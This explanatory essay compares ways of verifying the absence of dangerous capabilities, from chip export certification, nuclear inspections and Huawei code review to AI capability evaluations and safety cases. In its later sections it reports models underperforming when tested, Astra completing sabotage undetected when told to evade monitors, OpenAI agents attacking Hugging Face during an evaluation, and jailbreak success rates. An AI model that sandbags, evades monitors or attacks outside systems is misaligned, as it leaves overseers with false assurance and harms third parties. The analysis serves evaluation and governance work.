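| vi | A list of intended remote users in, or controlled from, China, Russia and six other places | The buyer's customer records |
| vii | A buyer that rents out computing will keep barred parties out and will not pass trained models to undisclosed users | The buyer's later conduct |
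| viii | A description of the buyer's physical security | A site visit |
| ix | A qualified laboratory will review every shipment before export | The laboratory's certificate |

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not hold a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and may gain nothing from the export except its fee. Chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States anyway, which makes testing them there less awkward. Mint's *Trump administration enacts security rules for Nvidia's China chip sales* explains that they take this route so that the government can collect its 25% share of the sales like a tariff.

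These conditions resemble the old rules in Gujarat, where the auditor had no stake in the factory but depended on it for work. The chip rule does not assign a laboratory, and the laboratory sends its certificate to the exporter, who passes it on. The bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory until the exporter finds another. This is a strong threat if the bureau is likely to catch a false report. Under the rule, officials will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but no one has to repeat the laboratory's measurements.

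The laboratory can test a representative sample that it selects itself from a batch, instead of testing every chip. The rule does not set a sample size. This may not matter much for checking the design, because chips of one model come off the same production line and perform alike. A small sample is far weaker evidence that nobody has added faster chips to the shipment. If 1% of the shipment were faster chips, a random sample of 20 would include at least one only 18% of the time.

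A laboratory can run the chips and confirm that their processing power, memory capacity and data rates are no higher than the exporter stated. It cannot measure military use, because a chip that trains a weather model today can train a targeting model next year without any physical change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in its press announcement that the tests verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule itself has the laboratory confirm "technical capabilities and functions", and its examples are all performance figures.

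To rule out military use, then, the exporter relies on the buyer. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau says that the buyer will use "rigorous" procedures to screen its customers, but item v requires the exporter only to obtain and submit a description of those procedures. In Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions*, Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, said that the government would struggle to enforce the screening requirements on Chinese cloud companies. He estimated that the rule could let about two million such chips into China. Jay Goldberg, an equities analyst, doubted that the cap on volume would be easy to enforce either. Sceptics quoted by Mint thought that security guarantees from large Chinese technology companies could be ineffective, since some of those companies have been linked to the Chinese military.

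The administration replies that the chips are well behind Nvidia's best, and that selling them discourages Chinese firms from catching up. This is an argument for accepting some military use as a consequence of the policy, not evidence that there will be none. The relying party may also be in a hurry. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three unnamed people, the head of the bureau pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

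The bureau has since tightened the surrounding rules. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed places, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. Under an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 570 chips at the January ceiling. The rule also makes it harder for exporters to benefit from not checking. An exporter who claims not to know should have records of how the data centre screens its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote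 Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list the nine certifications among the main changes in the November rule. But according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule amends the section of the regulations that contains the January policy, adding licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. Anyone about to sign the certifications should therefore work from the current text.

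### Measuring whether an object is a nuclear weapon

Arms inspectors, unlike chip laboratories, are often not allowed to open an item and test what is inside, because the host has military secrets to protect even when there is no nuclear weapon. On 8 March 2023 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) tested an inspection under such limits at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland.

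*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) describes an imagined treaty under which the United States and Russia have moved their non-strategic nuclear weapons, such as bombs for fighter aircraft, away from the bases where they could be loaded. Inspectors visit a base to confirm that none are left. Neither side has to reveal how many weapons it owns or how they work. This makes the scheme more realistic than counting warheads, since Russia rejected the intrusive checks that the United States proposed in 2020.

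The inspecting country announces where its team will enter the host country, and names the base only after the team arrives. The host then has an hour to stop any closed vehicle or container large enough to hold a weapon from leaving the base. It gives the inspectors a diagram that marks each building as a possible weapons store or as auxiliary. The inspectors walk around to check the diagram, choose which stores to enter, and may select up to three items there for closer examination. The host can cover sensitive objects first. The inspectors may also ask to look closely at two auxiliary buildings. If the host refuses, they photograph the outside and a joint commission takes up the dispute.

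Three items is a very small sample. If a store held 30 closed containers and one contained a bomb, three random choices would find it 10% of the time. The designers narrow the search by excluding any container too small for the weapons the base used to hold. Podvig also argues that the inspectors are looking for the base's whole stock rather than a single bomb. To hide it, a host would have to move it in several vehicles or aircraft while satellites might be watching.

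He does not expect inspectors to catch many violators directly. He writes that past inspections rarely uncovered a violation that way, and that the most reliable sign of one was a host that would not cooperate. Such a refusal is more informative than the American navy's silence in Kobe, because the host has agreed in advance to answer questions and has no general policy of refusing.

*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports radiation measurements that tested how well inspectors could clear a closed container. A Swiss government laboratory prepared four bunkers with one container in each. Two held radioactive material and two were empty, and the inspectors did not know which. In one pair of bunkers they measured neutrons, which plutonium gives off. In the other they measured gamma rays, which work better for detecting uranium.

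| What the container held | Measurement | Count | Alarm level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californium, a neutron source | Neutrons, 150 seconds | 4,485 | 28 | Anomaly, correctly |
| Nothing | Neutrons, 150 seconds | 45 | 28 | Anomaly, wrongly |
| Depleted uranium | Gamma rays in the uranium range, 300 seconds | 1,744 | 52 | Anomaly, correctly |
| Nothing | Gamma rays in the plutonium range, 450 seconds | 130 above background | 146 | Absence confirmed, narrowly |

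The inspectors measured the natural neutron background, then recorded an anomaly if the container's neutron count exceeded it by four standard deviations. Chance alone should produce a false alarm at that level less than once in a thousand measurements, but one of the two empty containers triggered one. After the experiment, when all the sources had been removed, the researchers measured again in the same bunker and got a count of 1.5 instead of 45. They concluded that neutrons had leaked in from the source next door.

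The inspectors could not move the container, so they had taken the background reading outside the bunker, and that reading did not include the leak. A reading inside, with the container gone, would have included it. The gamma measurement had a similar problem, because the detector faced the bunker wall for the background reading and the doors for the actual measurement. This difference in direction probably explains an increase of about 7%, which brought an empty container close to triggering a second false alarm.

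A thick layer of metal could hide a weapon from a simple detector. New START, the US–Russian treaty that served as a model for the neutron test, avoids this by banning containers during the measurement. With the Menzingen team's gamma device, the operator checks for shielding by placing a strong caesium source behind the container and measuring how much of its radiation gets through. If too little does, the device reports an inconclusive result. This third option would be useful in other tests, since a tester who has to choose between "present" and "absent" may record a blocked test as "absent".

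The inspectors correctly flagged both containers that held sources, but two successes are very weak evidence of how often the method would miss one. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, and the exact equation gives an upper bound of 78% on the miss rate. The sources were also easy to detect, because the containers blocked almost no radiation. The experiment showed that two teams could carry out the procedure in the field, and it revealed a cause of false alarms that laboratory preparation had not.

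It did not include a host that was trying to cheat. Lepowsky and colleagues point out that a host could hide a radioactive source nearby during the background reading, which would raise the alarm level and might let a real weapon pass. A host could also store weapons in parts and keep the nuclear components in places that inspectors do not enter. Proposals in the 1980s would have given the United States warheads with nuclear parts that crews would insert later. Inspectors looking for such parts would have to examine quite small boxes, so the size limit that made the search manageable would be of little use.

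### The British centre that read Huawei's code

Unlike inspectors who use radiation detectors to find a known material, British officials who worried about Huawei had no signature to look for, because a hidden way into a phone network can be a few ordinary-looking lines of code. From 2010 they had specialists examine the company's products at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford.

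Huawei owned the centre through a subsidiary, but the government controlled much of the centre's work, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, approved the programme of work and sponsored the staff for the level of security clearance that intelligence officers need. The agency's chief executive chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, of which 24 examined a single product and five a whole installation in an operator's network.

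The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), it could give "only limited assurance" that it was possible to mitigate them sufficiently in the long term. It repeated that phrase in 2019 and, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, in 2020.

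One reason was that nobody could be sure the centre was examining the right software. Engineers write a program as source code, which a computer converts into the binary file that runs on the equipment. The centre's specialists had only the source code, so the software in use was potentially different from what they had scrutinised, as the telecoms news site Commsrisk reported in 2018. The agency wanted the centre to be able to build each binary from the source code it held and show that the result was equivalent to the installed version. By the end of 2020 Huawei had made this possible for eight product builds and promised it for all official releases of the network products it sold in Britain. The ministry's clause in the invented example deals with the same problem by identifying the model with a digital fingerprint.

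Another reason was the quality of the code. In 2018 the agency found that Huawei did not sufficiently control security-critical software from other companies, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. One such component was an old operating system that lost mainstream support in 2020. At the end of that year, a quarter of the equipment boards that used it still needed a fix. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in fixed-line equipment and traced them to particularly poor code.

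Huawei corrected all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality that year. The board's view is reasonable because if specialists find new flaws each time they look, the product probably contains others they have missed, and correcting the known ones does little to change that.

The board's 2019 report also shows how easily readers can turn a limited finding into a certificate of absence. According to a law firm's summary, Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the report said that the defects were not believed to result from Chinese state interference. Li and Soo's *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* reported that the board had "ruled out" such interference as the cause. The more cautious wording fits what the centre could know. A planted flaw can look like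 a careless mistake, so specialists can find it and have it repaired without learning why it was there. An attacker can also use a careless mistake as easily as a planted flaw, so the operators' networks were at risk either way.

The reports on Huawei were critical even though the company agreed the centre's budget, whereas the auditors in Gujarat had been lenient. This suggests that public control over the work program and the board mattered more than ownership. Ernst & Young, the accounting firm, checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was influencing the centre, and the board was satisfied with the results. But in 2020 Huawei was late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre had requested. A contractual dispute also limited the agency's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the board objected to this in its report.

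A change in the products weakened the centre's work more than any of these problems did. In May 2020 the United States tightened its restrictions on supplying Huawei with technology. The British agency feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about some of Huawei's products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them.

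## Testing an AI model for a dangerous capability

The specialists in Banbury could at least read Huawei's code. Nobody can yet tell from reading the billions of numbers that make up an AI model whether it can break into a network or help someone grow a virus, so testers have to run the model and see what it does. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it usually does. Testers rule out a capability when they conclude from such evidence that the model is below the relevant capability threshold.

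### Why random sampling does not carry over to a model

An inspector can pick cameras from a delivery at random and draw conclusions about the rest. A tester can give a model 299 attempts at an attack. If they all fail, the tester can use the rule of three to put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. But that bound applies only to the prompt, tools, time limit and computing budget the tester chose.

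Let s(m) be the model's success rate when someone uses it by method m. The 299 attempts measure s(m₀), where m₀ is the tester's own method. The relying party needs to know

the largest s(m) over every method m that an attacker could find,

which is at least as high as s(m₀) and may be far higher. There is no list of methods from which to draw a sample. A random draw would help little even if there were one, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They look for one that works and then keep using it. If one prompt in a million unlocked the attack, a random sample would almost certainly miss it, but once somebody had posted it online, anyone could use it.

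Attackers can also try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Some developers allow for this when they report results. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, according to the system card it published with the model in July 2025, which describes the model's testing and safeguards. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five would have a 93% chance of solving an exercise at least once in 12 attempts.

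Testers cannot sample the methods, so they have to search for the best one and then argue that they have come close enough to it.

### The argument from inability

Engineers in other dangerous industries present such reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest kind for AI is the inability argument, sketched in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024): the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

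*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to hacking. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote it when developers argued that their models were safe mainly because they lacked dangerous capabilities. The template starts from the broad claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. For each step, it records the assumption that makes the step valid and the ways the step could fail, called "defeaters".

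The developer begins by defining the harm by its attacker, method and target, for example a person without technical training who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues advise testing the least demanding attacks first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This testing works only for known kinds of attack, so for new kinds they rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline.

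The next step is to set the threshold. In the example, the model must not raise the untrained person to the next tier, "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues described the acceptable risk in words instead of as a probability, because nobody could reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm. As a result, people can disagree about what counts as an apprentice.

The developer can't test a model's ability to attack a power grid on a real one, so it chooses tasks that stand in for the attack. Hacking tests often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. These are easy to grade because the model either produces the string or doesn't. The argument that the model lacks the capability holds only if a model that fails the exercises would also fail the real attack. One of the listed reasons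 to doubt the argument is that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at.

The testers then try to elicit the capability. They try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, write software that lets it work through a long task, and train it further on examples of success. They should also switch off the safeguards, since a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Goemans and colleagues suggest continuing until no remaining failure has a trivial fix and further effort brings little improvement.

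The resulting score means little without a human baseline. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, compared the model with people on three biology tests:

| Test | Human baseline | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | Average person tested: 40% | Above |
| Finding the error in a laboratory protocol | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | Below both |
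| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Expert at the 80th percentile: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | Above the 63%, below the 80% |

To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the tester needs to know how an untrained attacker performs with ordinary internet searches, how an apprentice performs, and how much closer the model brings the attacker to the apprentice's level. A developer could truthfully report from this table that the model beats people or that it falls short of experts, but neither is quite the right comparison for this claim.

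The developer should also leave a margin for later improvement. In a hypothetical test, an untrained person solves 10% of the tasks and an apprentice 40%. If the developer accepts any score below 40%, a slightly better prompt could push the model over that threshold a week after release. If it sets the limit at 25%, outsiders would have to raise the score considerably before the conclusion became false.

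Finally, the developer concludes that the model is below the threshold or that it cannot rule the capability out. This conclusion is less certain than any single step behind it. If an argument depends on six independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74%. Goemans and colleagues treated each claim as either true or false, but proposed assigning probabilities to claims in future work.

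### Elicitation is the weakest step

An outsider can review a list of attackers or tasks and point out what is missing. Gaps in an elicitation effort are much harder to spot, because they are prompts or tools that the testers didn't think of. When extra effort stops improving the score, the testers know only that they have exhausted their own methods, and a foreign intelligence service may have better training examples, such as a private collection of software flaws.

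Limiting how many tokens (short pieces of words) a language model can read and write during a test can change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, but says that it understates what they can do. A supplier could quote the lower figure in a certificate without mentioning the limit.

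Ordinary technical faults have the same effect. While SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing ChatGPT agent for OpenAI, the model began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches and calculations. On some tests it scored below an older OpenAI model. Testers who looked only at the scores might have recorded that the model lacked the ability. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, or underperform in the test. Goemans and colleagues considered this hypothetical in 2024, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its Astra model could do it undetected in adversarial tests.

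Stand-in tasks often give misleading results too, but many of them make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a practice network without defenders is easier to attack than a bank's network, and a written biology test doesn't require laboratory skill. The supplier may lose a sale because of that kind of error, whereas poor elicitation leads the relying party to accept a capability it wanted to keep out.

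### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Language models do well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models also help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

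For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by as much as 2.6.

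Other measures favoured the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive. But they did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test they had planned.

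The participants' records suggest why strong written scores did not lead to success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had little way to notice these errors. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better in the cell task.

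### Why no significant difference is not proof of absence

A supplier could summarise the trial as "no significant difference" and invite a buyer to conclude that the models gave no help. To judge that conclusion, the buyer needs to know how often the trial would have detected help if the models had given any.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder, and the internet group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

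Suppose a buyer initially thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. A trial of this kind would find no significant difference 64% of the time if AI doubles the odds, and about 95% of the time if it has no effect. By Bayes' rule, the null result should lower the buyer's estimate of the probability that AI doubles the odds from 50% to only about 40%.

A trial would need about 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that doubling, by the usual approximation. Such a trial would be expensive, since each participant in this one had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

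A better way to test for absence is to decide in advance how much help would be too much, and to conclude that the capability is absent only if the whole interval is below that limit. The combined estimate supports a certificate with a limit of threefold help on a typical task, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62, but not one with a limit of twofold help. A reader told only that there was "no significant difference" would not know which limit had been met.

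The tasks also differ from a real attempt to make a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it, so success would not have shown that a beginner could do the whole job alone. But the participants were not skilled at getting help from the models, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but poor evidence about what a persistent attacker could do with a newer model.

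### From "no evidence" to "cannot rule out"

Developers have responded to this problem by increasingly adding safeguards when they can no longer show that a model is not dangerous, rather than waiting for proof that it is. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that required stricter safeguards under the company's policy, so it released the model with those safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025).

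Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, its term for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single one standing out.

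The evidence was mixed. SecureBio gave the model ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the older model. Seven outside experts rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. Adding the safeguards was reasonable given these results, but the "High" label does not prove that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

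In hacking, OpenAI moved from doubt to a positive finding within a month. A model meets its "Critical" threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of preliminary tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out this level in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and continued testing.

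On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. On that test Astra far outperformed the company's previous model and used two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

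The browser attack is much stronger evidence than any of the scores, because a working attack disproves a claim that the model is incapable, whatever the testers' other methods missed. Deciding whether the model met the definition still took some judgement, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover only a few.

### Anthropic's line between known and new weapons

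Anthropic sets two thresholds for a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the very rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Anthropic (2026) reports that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same determination for Claude Opus 5 in July.

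The two halves of this finding rest on different evidence. Automated tests are fairly informative for CB-1, because known weapons have known steps that a tester can write questions about. Testers cannot write an answer key for a weapon that does not exist, so Anthropic also uses human experts and participants to test its most capable models. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for a similar finding on Claude Mythos 5.1, highlighted the company's dependence on these labour-intensive evaluations. A small panel of experts can show that a model makes serious mistakes, but it cannot easily show that no skilled team could work around them.

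In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It now gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than Opus 5, which also restrict some legitimate biology research. The broader safeguards are a sensible response to a model near the threshold. A judgement that a model has not crossed CB-2 does not mean that it gives no help with new weapons.

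The two cards that followed rely partly on comparison with other models. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is below CB-2 because Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 and Sonnet 5.5 is less capable on most tests. Anthropic ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October, and compared the results with those of several stronger models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar comparison in May.

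This saves a lot of testing, and it is sound if the weaker model is weaker in every way that matters. Haiku 5.5 did better than two of the stronger models on part of one biology test, although it struggled with longer research tasks. If the finding for Opus 5.5 is wrong, the findings for the models that Anthropic compared with it could be wrong too.

The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic reworded CB-2, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a more demanding test, so a model could help a moderately resourced team considerably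 and still fall below it. A relying party that compares two findings of "not CB-2" should check that both used the same definition.

The version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also puts less weight on the yes-or-no answer and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had scored at or near the maximum on many tests, so Anthropic's conclusion about its risks involved judgement calls. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer support a claim that the model lacks the capability, and the developer has to find a harder test or rely on judgement.

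### How quickly a result expires

AISI's simulated attack shows how quickly a true statement about AI models can become false. AISI built a practice corporate network, called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Then, in April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

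A certificate issued in March stating that no model AISI had tested could complete the attack would have been correct for only a few weeks. It would also have given no warning, although the step count showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. Opus 4.6's failure to finish was, by itself, weak evidence that it couldn't. Under the exact equation used for sampling cameras, ten attempts without a success are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

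By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It completed the first practice network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three successes for the earlier checkpoint. That increase could be luck. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them, the newer one would have at least three more than the older one nearly one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second practice network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that network before. A certificate that gave only the model's public name would have covered both checkpoints.

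The trend across models suggests how large a margin has to be. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. If the doubling time is T months and the threshold is at tasks F times as long as the best current model can manage, the margin lasts about

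T × log₂F months.

A fourfold margin would last 16 months at the November estimate and a little over nine months at the February one. Someone who set the margin in November would have overestimated how long it would last by more than half a year.

This calculation applies to claims about the newest models in general. A single version with a fixed digital fingerprint doesn't learn after its developer stops training it, so a claim about it may last longer. The claim still becomes less reliable over time, because people find better prompts, build better tools and get cheaper computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the practice network, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further with the same model.

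The test networks had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. A relying party that is worried about a hardened network should treat the results as an early warning and ask for tests on a network more like its own.

Engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date from early development until they retire the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out. An AI developer can do the same if it records the model version, date, tools and budget with each test result. It can also list the events that require a new test, such as a new checkpoint, a large fall in computing costs or a published method that improves results on similar models.

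### When the capability is present but contained

A developer that cannot rule out a capability can still argue that its safeguards keep people from using it, which Goemans and colleagues call a control argument. They distinguish this from a trustworthiness argument, in which the developer claims that the model could do the harm but reliably does not. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the current version of its policy assesses capabilities and safeguards together, so Anthropic can conclude that a risk is low without concluding that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

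Claims of inability and claims of containment need different tests. Testers check for inability by removing the safeguards and trying to make the model succeed at the task, and they check containment by leaving the safeguards on and trying to get past them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The capability tests apply to both forms, but a claim that safeguards contain the danger must specify which form it covers and who can get the other one.

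OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. This is a large improvement on the previous model, which refused 59%, but Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of requests. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried eight would have about an even chance of finding one that did. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including automated filters, limits on access and extra caution with suspicious accounts. A buyer therefore needs to know how often attackers get past all the safeguards together when they try for as long as a determined criminal would.

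Some of those layers depend on people and equipment outside the model to run the filters, respond to alerts, close accounts and protect the model's files from theft. A thief who copied the files could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot effectively take it offline later. Outsiders may also be unable to check the claim. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic's review of the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, says that a claim to have met OpenAI's security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

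Monitoring can become less effective as models improve. In September OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was less useful for catching misconduct than its predecessor's. When testers instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI also found that, without such instructions, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. That finding supports an argument that the model is trustworthy, but it does not make monitoring more effective.

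Safeguards also work only where they are switched on. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that ran without the safeguards OpenAI then used for customers. OpenAI later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

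## Making a model's lack of a capability a legal condition

Developers that cannot rule out a capability now usually add safeguards and release the model. Early drafts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, offered a similar choice. They would have exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they certified that a large model lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Developers that could not certify this would have had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and put safeguards in place before release. The Assembly removed the certification option in June, the legislature passed the rest of the bill in August, and the governor vetoed it in September.

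### What the developer had to exclude

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and models likely to perform as well as those. According to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill's 20 March text, the central test was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Developers who met this test could make a "positive safety determination". Developers had to include a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes people might make to the model after training.

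A capability was hazardous if someone could use the model to cause one of four harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting by itself in a way that would be criminal for a human
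- other threats of comparable severity

Some of this was well drafted. The developer had to allow for changes including further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards, so it could not qualify by showing that its model refused dangerous requests. It had to argue that the model was unable to cause the harm. Capabilities also counted if they appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further to elicit them.

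Other parts would have been very hard to test. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, objected that developers could hardly assess a $500 million damage threshold in preliminary testing. A tester can find out whether a model can take over a practice network, but the damage from a real attack also depends on the victim's backups and how quickly its staff respond. The fourth harm was open-ended, and the bill gave no figure for "come close" or for the safety margin. The ministry's clause in the invented example specifies a network, a time limit and a success rate, whereas each developer would have had to choose its own under SB 1047.

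### Before and after training

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, as Wiener introduced it in the California Senate on 7 February 2024, let a developer claim at two points that a model lacked the capability.

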